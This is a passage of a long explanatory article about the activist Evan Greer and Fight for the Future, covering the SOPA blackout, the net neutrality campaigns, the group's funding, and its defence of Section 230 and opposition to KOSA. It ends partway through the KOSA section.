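# Evan Greer: from touring musician to director of Fight for the Future

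## How did Evan Greer go from touring musician to director of Fight for the Future?

Evan Greer (born 1985) is an American musician, writer and activist from Boston. She directs Fight for the Future, a US group that campaigns on digital rights, meaning civil liberties such as free expression and privacy as they apply to the internet and other digital technology. She came to the job from anti-war organising and years of touring with an acoustic guitar, and she still makes records.

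Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson, who had met at high school in Worcester, Massachusetts, founded Fight for the Future in October 2011. Like Greer, they came to internet politics through music. Ian Dunham (2016), in *Fight for the Future and Net Neutrality*, traces their path to Downhill Battle, a project the two ran soon after college. Downhill Battle attacked the major record labels' use of copyright, promoted file sharing as civil disobedience and tried to help people the record industry was suing. It also campaigned for the free distribution of *The Grey Album*, an unlicensed mix of Beatles and Jay-Z recordings.

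Fight for the Future started with money from the Media Democracy Fund, a grant-maker. By 2016, Dunham found, its funders included the Ford, Knight and Shuttleworth foundations and two companies, Yelp and Reddit. It then had a staff of ten, including the founders, in places as far apart as Boston and Brazil. Unlike many of its peers, it had no office in Washington, and its staff still work remotely.

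Fight for the Future is a 501(c)(4) organisation, the US tax code's category for "social welfare" groups. This status matters because the group spends much of its time getting people to phone their representatives about bills. A 501(c)(4) is generally exempt from federal income tax and may lobby without a fixed limit, as long as the lobbying serves its purpose. It may also support or oppose candidates if that is not its main activity. Donors usually cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes, whereas gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are deductible, but the law restricts a charity's lobbying and bars it from election campaigns. Fight for the Future also has a charitable arm with a separate board. Wilson sits on both boards and Cheng presides over the charity's, although the two founders left the staff in 2018.

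### Anti-war organising and college

Greer says her songs and her politics began together. In a 2019 interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, she told Chris Hughes-Zimmerman that she wrote her first song, an anti-war song, in high school, while the US was preparing to invade Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She felt she could not go around singing it without trying to do something about the war, so she helped organise a student walkout. She gave the same account in Vice's *One of America’s Most Prominent Net Neutrality Activists* (2019). Swarthmore's *Art as a Weapon*, a profile in her college's magazine from winter 2017, instead describes the song as being about the invasion of Iraq, which is probably a mistake.

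Iraq brought the larger protest. On Saturday 29 March 2003, days after the invasion began, tens of thousands of people gathered on Boston Common. It was the city's largest anti-war rally since Vietnam, according to Rebecca O’Brien, in *Thousands Protest On Boston Common*, her report for the Harvard student newspaper. The Daily Free Press, the student newspaper at Boston University, put the crowd at more than 30,000. Greer, still in high school, helped organise the protest, and it gave her a first audience of more than a few dozen people. (She has placed it "in the build-up to the Iraq war", which is slightly off if this is the rally she means.)

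United for Justice with Peace, a coalition of peace groups that formed after September 11, ran the rally, so Greer was one of many organisers. The Swarthmore profile's claim that she "successfully organized" the protest is therefore too generous, but she does seem to have played a real part. She remembers that representatives of speakers such as the historian Howard Zinn and the actor Susan Sarandon rang the house and were surprised to hear that she was taking the SATs, the US college admissions test.

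She went on to Swarthmore College, a small liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, and kept organising there. She could not combine her studies with full-time music, and left by the end of her second year. The college magazine still prints "'07" after her name because American colleges label students by the year they are due to graduate, whether or not they finish. If she enrolled on the usual schedule in 2003, she left in about 2005.

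### On the road

Greer began touring at once. Her own recollections of how much she toured vary a little. The Swarthmore profile gives 250 gigs a year, with runs of 30 shows in 30 days by Greyhound bus, each followed by a week off. In 2019, she spoke of about 300 days a year on tour in Shouts' *A Protest Music Interview*, and of "a couple hundred shows a year" in Vanyaland's *Evan Greer spurs on folk-punk activism with ‘She/her/they/them’*. These figures are roughly consistent, since not every day on tour includes a show. She played basements, living rooms, queer bars, protests and squatted social centres across North America and Europe. She lived on donations and sold CDs that she burned on her laptop.

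Evan Greer released her first album, *Never Surrender*, in 2009. On her website, she calls "Picket Line Song" and "I Want Something" the album's underground "hits". She shared stages with the folk singers Pete Seeger and Billy Bragg and the hip-hop group The Coup, and regularly toured with the protest singer Anne Feeney, a longtime friend.

Between shows on her tours, Greer ran workshops for unions, nonprofits and student groups. Her web page *Workshops for Youth & High School Students* offered five sessions just for teenagers, which she reported having taught in dozens of high schools and in youth detention centres. She also campaigned throughout this period. Personal Democracy's conference biography, *Evan Greer*, mentions work on causes from LGBTQ empowerment to the release of Arab and Muslim political prisoners. She told Vice that she had cooked with Food Not Bombs, a network of volunteers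 who give away meals, and that this kind of activism had taught her to get things done with whatever was available.

Greer, a folk-punk singer, turned towards internet policy because of how her songs spread online. With other songwriters in a group they named the Riot-Folk! Collective, she put her recordings on the Internet Archive, a free online library, for anyone to download. In a 2020 interview with Jillian C. York for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group in San Francisco, Greer said she would arrive in Prague, where she did not speak the language and had never sold a CD, and find some 200 punk kids who knew all the words. As a trans songwriter without a record label, writing about overthrowing capitalism, she did not expect record executives or *Rolling Stone* to find her an audience, but she had found one through the internet.

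Greer's free downloads were early, but they came after Napster, the service that made music file sharing a mass habit, although she told both Vice and York that they came before it. Napster launched in 1999, when she was about 14, and had gone offline under a court order by July 2001, before she wrote her first song.

Her second lesson from those years was about copyright. As a member of BMI, an organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, she received emails promoting stricter copyright law as a way to help struggling artists. She told York that none of those policies would have helped an independent artist like her. She has since distrusted laws that are presented as benevolent. Cheng and Wilson had started Downhill Battle with nearly the same view of copyright, though she doesn't explain in any of these interviews how she met them.

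### Joining the group

Greer began to slow her touring around 2010 because, as she told Vanyaland, "it wasn't feasible for me to keep touring at that pace". She was "kind of bummed out" at first, having built so much of her identity on being a full-time working artist. Then she joined Fight for the Future and found the work familiar, because it still involved reaching people emotionally and using something creative to bring them together. She gave the Swarthmore magazine a more practical reason, saying that people now depended on the internet "as much as water and electricity" to find a job or book a doctor's appointment, and that widening access to it could reduce inequality.

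None of these profiles and interviews gives a hiring date, but the group's press releases show that Greer was on the staff by autumn 2013. *Hundreds gather in NYC for debut of new NSA video* (2013), released by Fight for the Future on 16 October, lists her as press contact and "campaign manager". The night before, the group and its ally Demand Progress had projected a film about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, onto a building in Manhattan before a crowd of nearly 300. Greer said they had wanted something funny and clear enough "to send to your mom". The release came eleven months before the September 2014 online protest for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or charge extra for particular lawful sites and services.

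It is harder to tell how much earlier she arrived. Eight months before the film, the two groups issued *Demand Progress & Fight for the Future Deliver 300K Signatures Against CISPA* (2013), a release about a cybersecurity bill. It lists Cheng as Fight for the Future's press contact and does not mention Greer. This is weak evidence that Greer had not yet joined, since Cheng, as a co-founder, might well have taken the press calls even if Greer already worked there.

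The date Greer joined matters most for the mass online protest of January 2012 against SOPA and PIPA (the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act), two anti-piracy bills that Congress then shelved. Vice's interviewer wrote that Greer, "through her nonprofit", had helped organise those blackouts. No document from the time shows her on the staff then, and the nonprofit was Cheng and Wilson's. The Swarthmore profile also suggests that she joined later, since it describes the group she joined as already famous for the SOPA protest. She may still have taken part, as many people outside the group did.

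By mid-2014 Greer was near the centre of a still very small team. That June the group emailed its members asking for money to hire one full-time organiser, who would keep persuading websites to adopt encryption. The group signed the email "Evan, Holmes, Tiffiniy and the whole Fight for the Future team" (Fight for the Future, 2014).

### From campaign manager to director

Greer's later titles can be dated only from the sources that mention them. Her Personal Democracy biography calls her campaign director and refers to the "recent" net-neutrality protest of September 2014, so she had that title by about that autumn. She still held it in July 2017, when *Fast Company* interviewed her about net neutrality. The Benton Institute's *Meet the Woman Leading the Fight to Save Net Neutrality* summarises the interview.

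By May 2019, when Hughes-Zimmerman spoke to her, she was deputy director. She may have been promoted when the founders left in 2018, which falls inside that gap, though nobody seems to have recorded it. She was still deputy director in 2021, when *Alternative Press* magazine profiled her in *Evan Greer is here to share the queer history we never learned*. *Striking Chords & Defending Digital Human Rights*, a January 2024 episode of The Rhythm of Rebellion, contains the earliest dated use of "director" without "deputy". The series is by the musician Taina Asili, who had co-produced Greer's 2019 album. Greer's last promotion therefore came at some point in the nearly three years between the profile and the episode.

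Fight for the Future's *Staff*, as it stood on 1 December 2026, lists Greer as director. She develops the strategy and messaging behind all the group's campaigns, deals with legislators and the press, and leads the response to crises. She also sits on the advisory board of the Social Media Safety Index, in which GLAAD, an American LGBTQ media-advocacy organisation, assesses how well the large platforms protect LGBTQ users. Tech Policy Press' *Evan Greer*, an undated contributor's biography, still gives her older title of deputy director, as do some general reference entries.

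Greer's title is confusing because at many nonprofits the director is the person in charge. Fight for the Future has a separate executive director, Sarah Roth-Gaudette, who joined as chief operating officer in 2015 and took her present post in 2018. Her background is in management and fundraising, and she once ran a door-to-door canvassing operation that raised more than $20 million a year. The group credits her with doubling its budget and its team. It does not publish a chart of who reports to whom, but the two biographies suggest that Roth-Gaudette runs the organisation and Greer shapes what it says in public.

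Fight for the Future now has a staff of seventeen, several of whom lead their own campaigns. Caitlin Seeley George, the campaigns and managing director, leads the work on facial recognition (software that turns a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored ones). Sarah Philips directs the work on free expression and LGBTQ youth.

### Strategy over ideology

In September 2025 Greer looked back on these two decades in *Evan Greer on making music to meet the moment*, an interview with Amelia Mason for the Boston radio station WBUR. She said the main points of her politics had stayed roughly the same, but she had come to "focus more on strategy and less on ideology" and would now work with people of widely differing beliefs as long as they shared a goal. She had also learned to choose one thing, which for her was technology policy. She compared trying to put out every fire to trying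 to clean a whole messy house at once, because you get a little done, get tired and go and watch Netflix.

Greer's views had changed less than this may suggest. Six years earlier, Vice had asked her, half joking, whether the Congressional Review Act was punk. The act lets Congress overturn federal agencies' decisions. Fight for the Future had tried to use it to restore net neutrality, and by then was backing a new bill instead. Greer answered that she still thought the political system was broken at its roots and needed to be dismantled. She said she had only "gotten a lot better" at fighting for things that everyone called impossible, and that working inside the system was worthwhile, if only to limit the harm it did.

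Her songwriting has become freer as her day job has become more disciplined. In 2019 she told Hughes-Zimmerman that she liked "utilitarian political music", songs for a picket line or a jail cell, although she was already beginning to like gentler kinds. In 2025 she told Mason that not every record had to be, or should be, useful propaganda, and that an album could end on "a bit of a question mark".

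## How did the campaigns on SOPA, PIPA and net neutrality work, and what did they win?

Fight for the Future became known within four months of its founding for helping to stop SOPA and PIPA. Greer does not seem to have been on staff yet, so that campaign is more a part of the group's history than hers. The group then used the same methods to campaign for net neutrality. Her role in that campaign is much better documented, but its results are more mixed.

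### What SOPA and PIPA would have done

Both bills were aimed mainly at foreign sites that supplied Americans with pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. US courts could not easily reach the people who ran those sites, so the bills worked on the American companies the sites depended on. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*, a briefing for lawmakers from January 2012, explains the method. Under SOPA, the Attorney General could ask a federal court for an order against a foreign site and then serve it on four kinds of company:

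- Internet access providers had to stop their US subscribers reaching the site, including by preventing its domain name from leading to its address.
- Search engines had to stop linking to it.
- Payment firms had to stop processing payments to it from US customers.
- Advertising firms had to stop supplying it with adverts or running adverts for it.

Each company had five days to act, unless the court set a different deadline. PIPA's version was similar.

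SOPA would also have let copyright and trademark owners act against a site without going to court. An owner could write to the site's payment and advertising firms and state that the site was "dedicated to theft of U.S. property". The firms then had five days to cut it off, although the site could file a counter-notice. This applied to both American and foreign sites. The definition of such a site also covered operators who deliberately avoided confirming that infringement was probably going on, which alarmed companies that host whatever their users upload. Under PIPA, owners had to go to court first.

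Fight for the Future's publicity overstated what the bill would do. To get attention on the discussion site Reddit, Holmes Wilson wrote a headline warning that the film industry's trade association would soon be able to block Americans' access to any website. Chris Ruen (2012), who wrote a book against online piracy, called this a misrepresentation or an outright lie. The headline was false, since only the Attorney General could have had access blocked, and only with a court order. But rights holders could have cut off a site's income without going before a judge.

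SOPA had also changed by the time of the big protest. An amended version from December 2011 dropped the five-day deadline and no longer specified domain-name blocking, according to Managing IP's *SOPA*.

### The blackout

In Techdirt's *How The SOPA Blackout Happened* (2022), Tiffiniy Cheng recalls a phone call at Halloween 2011 when she and Wilson simultaneously suggested that sites shut themselves down, as SOPA might force them to. They built a widget that any site owner could use to cover a page with an explanation of the bill and a form for writing to Congress. On 9 November they phoned in to a meeting at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and proposed a protest for the following week. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, thought it was an awful idea. He admits in the site's *Remembering The Fight Against SOPA 10 Years Later* (2022) that he feared Congress would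 see how weak the coalition was if the protest fizzled.

The trial run on 16 November went well, though its size is uncertain. Cheng writes that tens of thousands of sites took part and produced close to 100,000 calls to Congress. Wilson, in an interview that Ruen quotes, remembered about 5,000 sites and said that the blogging platform Tumblr alone had produced 87,000 calls. If both are right about the calls, roughly nine in ten came from Tumblr users.

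Fight for the Future was one of several groups behind the blackout of 18 January 2012. Reddit announced on 10 January that it would go dark. Wikipedia's volunteers decided to join after a debate among more than 2,000 of them. Cheng says she spent weeks building consensus at Wikipedia, while Wilson said the group's first suggestion on a Wikipedia forum made no progress until Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, took it up in December. By January, Wilson said, the group's job was mostly to hand out tools and get out of people's way. Its page *Go On Strike!* gave site owners code for a 12-hour blackout, and let more cautious owners black out just their logo. Google kept its search engine running but linked to a petition.

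By their own count, organisers reached more than 115,000 participating sites, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say* (2012). The strike page also gives a total of 75,000 sites. In a tenth-anniversary fundraising email signed "Evan", Fight for the Future (2022) claimed more than 8 million phone calls in a single day, which is almost certainly wrong. The number probably comes from a statistic in Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012), which reported that more than 8 million American readers used Wikipedia to look up their representatives' contact details. Ars Technica guessed that this had led to tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of calls.

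The effect on Congress is much clearer. The news organisation ProPublica tallied lawmakers' public positions, and the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler sets out the counts in Techdirt's *Some Lessons Learned From The Fight Against SOPA/PIPA* (2022). On 18 January, 80 lawmakers supported the bills and 31 opposed them. A day later, 65 supported them and 101 opposed them, and the day after that it was 55 in favour and 205 against. On 20 January the leaders of both efforts postponed the bills, and neither came back.

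Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, mapped the links among 9,757 online stories about the bills and their predecessor. American Censorship, the site that Fight for the Future and its allies had built for the November protest, was the seventh most linked-to source in the debate. Benkler and his colleagues judged that the blackout "closed the deal", and that the small set of organisers who had worked on the issue for months probably helped to bring in the big sites. They largely rejected the explanation that Google and Facebook had simply out-lobbied Hollywood. Benkler was not neutral, since he thought the bills were a travesty. But Ruen, who thought the protest was a travesty, gave Fight for the Future even more credit and said the blackout would never have happened without it.

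The bills also had less political support than it seemed. Senator Ron Wyden had been holding up PIPA since May, and four days before the blackout the White House said it would not support a bill that reduced freedom of expression. Supporters of the bills had kept film stars away from Washington so the issue would not look like Hollywood's alone, according to MPR News' *Online companies win piracy fight* (2012). Many members of Congress said they had heard little from the entertainment industry and plenty from internet users.

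Cheng's claim that no one has introduced significant copyright legislation since then is too strong. In December 2020 Congress made it a felony to run a commercial pirate streaming service, a narrower version of a provision in SOPA. In January 2025 Zoe Lofgren, one of SOPA's main opponents in the House, introduced a site-blocking bill. The government could also already do a good deal against piracy without SOPA. The day after the blackout, the Justice Department seized Megaupload, the file-sharing site that SOPA's supporters had most often cited as the reason for the bill.

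### Net neutrality and the 2014 slowdown

The net neutrality dispute is about the last stretch of the network, the line or radio signal that connects a customer to the rest of the internet. Kimball's *Net Neutrality and the Battle for the Open Internet* (2022), a history sympathetic to the campaigners, explains that a few cable and phone companies control most of these connections in the US. These companies already charge their subscribers and would like to charge sites as well.

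Netflix's dispute with Comcast shows how this can happen. In the winter of 2013–14, Netflix's videos reached Comcast's customers more and more slowly because the links carrying them into Comcast's network were full. In February 2014 Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection, and speeds recovered. Each company blamed the other for the congestion, but Comcast also sold cable television, which competed with Netflix, so it had little reason to fix the problem quickly.

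The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates communications networks, adopted net neutrality rules in 2010. In January 2014 an appeals court threw most of them out because the FCC had used the wrong legal authority. US law allows much stricter regulation of "telecommunications services", such as telephone lines, than of "information services", and the FCC had classified broadband as an information service. Campaigners wanted the FCC to reclassify it as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act. The FCC's chair, Tom Wheeler, at first proposed weaker rules that would have left room for paid fast lanes.

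Fight for the Future and its allies Demand Progress, Free Press and Engine Advocacy responded with the Internet Slowdown of 10 September 2014, which reused the SOPA widget with a new image. Participating sites ran at normal speed but displayed the spinning symbol of a page that will not load, with a link for writing to the FCC, Congress and the White House. The protest reportedly produced 780,000 comments to the FCC in one day, a record, and about a fifth of the nearly 4 million received over the whole proceeding.

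In February 2015 the FCC voted 3–2 to put broadband under Title II and to ban providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or charging to prioritize it. An appeals court then upheld the rules twice, as New America's *What You Need to Know About the Fight to Save Net Neutrality* recounts.

This is the first of the group's big victories for which a source credits Greer with a specific role. In New America's *The Women Who Won Net Neutrality* (2015), Marvin Ammori, a lawyer who had worked on the campaign and sat on the group's board, called her a "relentless campaign director and press genius". Greer is one of dozens of people he names, along with the Stanford professor Barbara van Schewick, who met with Congress, the FCC and the White House more than 150 times. He also credited President Obama, Wheeler and the comedian John Oliver with critical roles. This evidence suggests that Greer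 helped get the public and the press to care, while others did the legal work and the FCC's three Democrats cast the votes.

### The repeal

In January 2017 Donald Trump made Ajit Pai, a Republican commissioner and former Verizon lawyer, the chair of the FCC, and Pai soon began to undo the rules. The group and its allies held a second day of action on 12 July. Estimates of how many sites took part range from over 50,000 to more than 125,000, and no independent count settles the difference. The higher figure, which Mary Alice Crim gave for Free Press (2018), may include people and organisations that signed up as well as websites.

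In an interview before the protest, summarised by the Benton Institute, Greer expected the fight to move to Congress and then the courts, but she was optimistic that the mobilisation would be so large that it would never get as far as the courts. The fight did go to Congress, and then it reached the courts.

She also insisted that the issue was not partisan. In Snopes' *Activists Prepare to Rally to Save Net Neutrality* (2017), she argued that supporters of free markets should want net neutrality because it protects competition. In a University of Maryland survey, 83 per cent of people, including 75 per cent of Republicans, opposed the repeal after being given the arguments for and against it, according to The Outline's *The fight for net neutrality is a test of our broken democracy*. But that August the group had helped put up billboards accusing three Republican House leaders of selling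 out to internet providers. "Backlash is our middle name," Greer told the New York Times, in Cecilia Kang's *Inside the Opposition to a Net Neutrality Repeal* (2017).

Pai thought the rules were unnecessary because market forces would stop providers from blocking or slowing sites. He also argued that Title II, written in 1934 for a telephone monopoly, discouraged companies from investing in their networks. Daniel Lyons, a law professor at Boston College, told Kang that campaigners had politicised a dry question of administrative law: whether antitrust law was enough to control broadband companies, and whether extra rules would do more harm than good.

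Some of the campaigners' fears proved exaggerated. One protester outside a Verizon store near Seattle worried that providers would sell access to websites in packages, like cable channels, but that did not happen. Supporters of the rules can reply that providers faced lawsuits and new state laws after the repeal, so those years were not a reliable test of what an unregulated market would do.

The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules on 14 December 2017, again by 3–2. Greer spent the day with four colleagues in a shared office in Boston and told The Outline she felt "psyched" because Pai had caused so much outrage that Congress might now act.

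### The fake comments

In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received in 2017 were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, through marketing firms that mostly made up people's consent. The report found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names, and about 1.6 million more on that side came from unknown sources.

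So neither side could fairly cite the total as a measure of opinion. Fight for the Future's share is more credible. According to Kang, about two million comments came through a site it helped to run. If those were all genuine, they made up almost half of the genuine comments. The group had noticed the problem early, and in 2017 it built a site called Comcastroturf where people could check whether someone had used their name. Comcast threatened the group with legal action over the site, then backed down.

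But even two million real comments could not have forced the FCC to keep the rules, because the agency has to consider the arguments in comments, not count them as votes.

### Congress, California and the courts

The group next tried to overturn the repeal through the Congressional Review Act. A resolution under this law can pass each house by a simple majority, because senators cannot use the filibuster, which usually means a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. The resolution takes effect if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. On 16 May 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to cancel the repeal, with three Republicans joining the Democrats.

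Vice called Greer and her organisation instrumental in the vote. Greer rightly called it a "massive collaboration". Volunteers held 1,300 meetings with members of Congress and their staff between August and December 2017, according to Free Press, under a project the groups ran together.

House leaders did not take up the resolution, and supporters could not gather enough members' signatures to force a vote. Fight for the Future put up a website naming the House Democrats who had not signed and showing how much money each had received from telecoms companies. The resolution lapsed at the end of the year. In April 2019 the House, now under Democratic control, voted 232 to 190 to pass a bill restoring the 2015 rules, but the Senate's Republican leaders never brought it to a vote.

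The campaign's most lasting success came in California. In June 2018 a state assembly committee removed much of the substance from a net neutrality bill. The group joined the public outcry with calls, advertising and crowdfunded billboards, and lawmakers restored what had been cut. During the same months it emerged that Verizon had slowed the data connection of a fire department fighting a huge wildfire. Verizon called this a customer-service mistake. The slowdown came from a data limit in the department's plan, so it was not a clear breach of net neutrality. California's law bans blocking, slowing and paid priority, and also stops providers from exempting chosen services from a customer's data limit in return for payment.

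The Trump administration sued to block California's net neutrality law, and the state held off enforcing it. In October 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of the federal rules but ruled that the agency could not bar every state from making its own. The Biden administration dropped the lawsuit in 2021, the law took effect, and another appeals court upheld it in January 2022.

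At the federal level, the FCC restored net neutrality in April 2024, again by 3–2. The rules never took effect. An appeals court suspended them that summer and struck them down on 2 January 2025, ruling that broadband is an information service and that the FCC therefore had no authority to impose them. Courts had deferred to the FCC when the law was ambiguous, which let each new FCC majority reclassify broadband, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. In August 2025 Free Press and other groups that had defended the rules decided not to appeal.

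A future FCC would therefore struggle to bring the rules back by itself, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The remaining protections are state laws, of which California's is the strongest. Washington State also has general rules, while some states, such as Oregon, cover only providers that do business with public bodies.

### Who paid for it?

The group's critics say it was working for technology companies all along. Ruen raised the question in 2012, when Fight for the Future had received $300,000 from the Media Democracy Fund and was about to get another $759,000. He pointed out that the group, as a 501(c)(4), did not have to name its donors.

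David Lowery, who sings in the rock bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven and has taught at the University of Georgia, made the charge more bluntly, calling the group "astroturf", a fake grassroots organisation funded by Silicon Valley. The evidence offered is tax documents said to show large gifts from companies including Yelp and the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, but the sourcing is poor. Union Square did share the group's aims and had organised a letter from investors against PIPA.

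Better evidence suggests that company money was a small part of the budget. In 2017 Kang reported that the group took nothing from the biggest technology companies. Its largest Silicon Valley donors included the search engine DuckDuckGo, which gave $25,000, and Yelp, which gave $10,000. Together these gifts made up about 2 per cent of its $1.5 million annual budget. Besides its foundation grants, the group received money from some wealthy individuals in the industry, including Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. The group can keep donors private, so outsiders cannot check the whole list.

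The group's actions are better evidence of its independence from tech companies than its accounts are. In 2012 it and Google both opposed SOPA and PIPA, which proves little either way. By 2015 Greer was criticising Facebook in front of a hall of telecoms executives in London. The Irish Times reported that she called Internet.org, the company's scheme for getting more of the world online, a "walled garden" that would deepen the digital divide. In 2017 Google and Facebook were fairly quiet about the repeal of net neutrality rules, while the group fought it for months. It later campaigned against Amazon and Spotify. Smaller donors may still have had their own reasons to give, such as Yelp, which had been complaining to regulators about Google for years.

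## Why does Greer defend Section 230 and oppose the Kids Online Safety Act?

Greer's defense of Section 230 is the position that most exposes her to the accusation of serving technology companies' interests. This 1996 US provision generally shields online services, from Facebook and Google to tiny forums, from liability for what their users post. Greer defends it because she expects platforms that face lawsuits over users' posts to delete them, starting with posts by people who have powerful enemies. For much the same reason, she opposes the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a proposed law that would give platforms legal duties towards minors.

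### How Section 230 works

Congress wrote Section 230 after two court rulings from the early years of the consumer internet. Reason's *Abortion Rights Advocates Ask DOJ To Defend Section 230* explains that, under the two rulings together, a site that moderated its users' posts became responsible for all of them, while a site that moderated nothing could escape liability.

Section 230 provides two main protections. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher of something another person posted, so the victim of a defamatory post can sue its author but not the site. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if the material is legal. Sherwin Siy of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, described how both protections apply to the site in Fight for the Future's *Disinformation and human rights experts* (2021). If one editor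 defames somebody, neither the foundation nor the other editors are liable. The editors can also remove lawful text that breaks their own standards, such as the rule against original research.

Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal charges or cover content that they create or help to develop. It also does not cover intellectual property claims, so the SOPA protest, an earlier fight over platform liability, concerned different rules.

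Congress added another exception in 2018 with FOSTA-SESTA, a law against online sex trafficking. It exposed platforms to some civil suits and state prosecutions over trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution. Companies closed much more than trafficking sites. Reddit shut forums where sex workers discussed safety, and Craigslist dropped its personal ads, according to Brookings' *Children's online safety laws are failing LGBTQ youth*.

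Greer often cites FOSTA-SESTA as a warning. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees with her. In his office's *Wyden Statement Mark Zuckerberg’s Proposal to Roll Back Section 230*, he said FOSTA-SESTA had done "virtually nothing to stop sex trafficking". Wyden was defending his own work, but Congress's auditors found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new offence only once.

### A post by an abortion fund

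Suppose an abortion fund, a charity that helps people pay for abortions, posts an offer to cover travel to a state where abortion is legal. Someone in Texas threatens to sue the platform unless it removes the post. He cites SB 8, a 2021 Texas law that lets private citizens sue for at least $10,000 from anyone who aids or abets an abortion that breaks its rules. His claim is weak, because the abortion would take place legally in another state.

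Under Section 230, the platform's lawyers can reply that someone else wrote the post and that the provision overrides state laws that would make the platform liable for it. A judge can then dismiss the case early, before the expensive work of exchanging documents and questioning witnesses. The man can still sue the fund, but the platform has little reason to take the post down.

Without Section 230, the platform would have to win the case on its merits. It would argue that SB 8 does not cover travel to another state, that hosting a post is not aiding an abortion, and that the First Amendment protects the fund's speech. It would have a good chance of winning. In 1975 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Virginia newspaper editor who had printed an advertisement for abortions in New York.

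But winning costs money, and after receiving the letter the platform can no longer say it did not know about the post. Other people can send the same letter. The post earns the platform almost nothing, and the fund usually cannot sue to get it restored. The cheapest choice is to delete the post, even though it is lawful, and perhaps to delete similar ones before anyone complains.

### Greer's case for keeping it

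Greer and her colleague Lia Holland made this argument in Wired in 2022, soon after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. In *Section 230 Is a Last Line of Defense for Abortion Speech Online*, they pointed out that Section 230 protects platforms from criminal as well as civil liability under state law. They predicted that without it, many platforms would "race to the bottom" and comply with the most restrictive states instead of spending tens of millions of dollars in court. LGBT Tech's *The Implications of Weakening Section 230 on the LGBTQ+ Community* quotes this passage. Anti-abortion groups were already working on restrictive state laws. Lawfare, which interviewed Greer about the article, cites a model state bill that would make it a crime to host a website that "encourages or facilitates" efforts to obtain an illegal abortion.

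Greer went further in Fight for the Future's *Congress must pause all Section 230 legislation* (2023). She said that repeal would "immediately allow states to ban information" on abortion and gender-affirming care. This is an overstatement, because the First Amendment would still limit what states could ban. She also said that SB 8 targets online speech, although that law does not mention websites. Neither mistake undermines her prediction about platforms, because a company may delete a post that it could legally keep.

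Her other main argument is that weakening Section 230 would hurt Facebook's smaller competitors. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, proposed to Congress that platforms should have to show they had "adequate" systems for finding and removing problematic content. Fortune (2021) reported that he wanted the standard to depend on a service's size, and wanted no liability for posts those systems missed. "Of course Facebook wants to see changes to Section 230," Greer replied. She said Facebook could afford the lawyers and lobbyists that a weaker law would require, while smaller platforms could not, and that Facebook would happily suppress posts in bulk to avoid liability.

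This argument works well against Zuckerberg's proposal, because Facebook had already built such systems and its rivals would have had to catch up. It is weaker against full repeal, which would expose Facebook to lawsuits over billions of posts. A rule may also be good even if it benefits Facebook.

That October, House Democrats proposed removing Section 230's protection from content that platforms promote with personalised algorithms. In Fight for the Future's *Democrats are ignoring marginalized communities with proposed bill that carves up Section 230* (2021), Greer said she would support the bill if it really made Facebook turn off its News Feed algorithm. But she expected platforms to keep their algorithms and use them to promote safe corporate material, making the feed "like Disneyland". The bill exempted small sites, but she noted that the liberal site Daily Kos, with 6 million monthly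 visitors, would be too large to qualify.

Not every civil-rights group agrees with Greer. In February 2021 she said that the SAFE TECH Act, another Democratic bill to narrow Section 230, would make the internet "almost completely unusable for activism and organizing", according to Common Dreams' *Leading Digital Rights Group Warns Section 230 Reform Bill Will Boost Big Tech* (2021). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law endorsed it, arguing in *Civil rights laws will significantly benefit from Hirono Warner Section 230 reform* that the bill would make it easier to hold online businesses to account when they break civil-rights laws. More than 70 other rights groups had signed a letter on Greer's side.

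### What KOSA would require

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced KOSA in February 2022. It would leave Section 230 in place and add new duties for services that minors use. The descriptions in Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) cover these main parts of the Senate version:

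- Platforms must take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. This is the "duty of care".
- Minors' accounts must start with the strongest privacy settings.
- Platforms must give parents controls and address features that keep children scrolling.
- Users must have a way to report harms and get a response.
- Independent auditors must examine the platforms.

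The dispute is mostly about the bill's duty of care. Supporters say the duty concerns product design, such as endless scrolling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues in *Why EFF Does Not Think Recent Changes Ameliorate KOSA's Censorship* that the harms it covers depend on the content of speech. Whether a recommendation system makes a teenager anxious, for example, depends largely on what it recommends, even though the system itself is a design feature.

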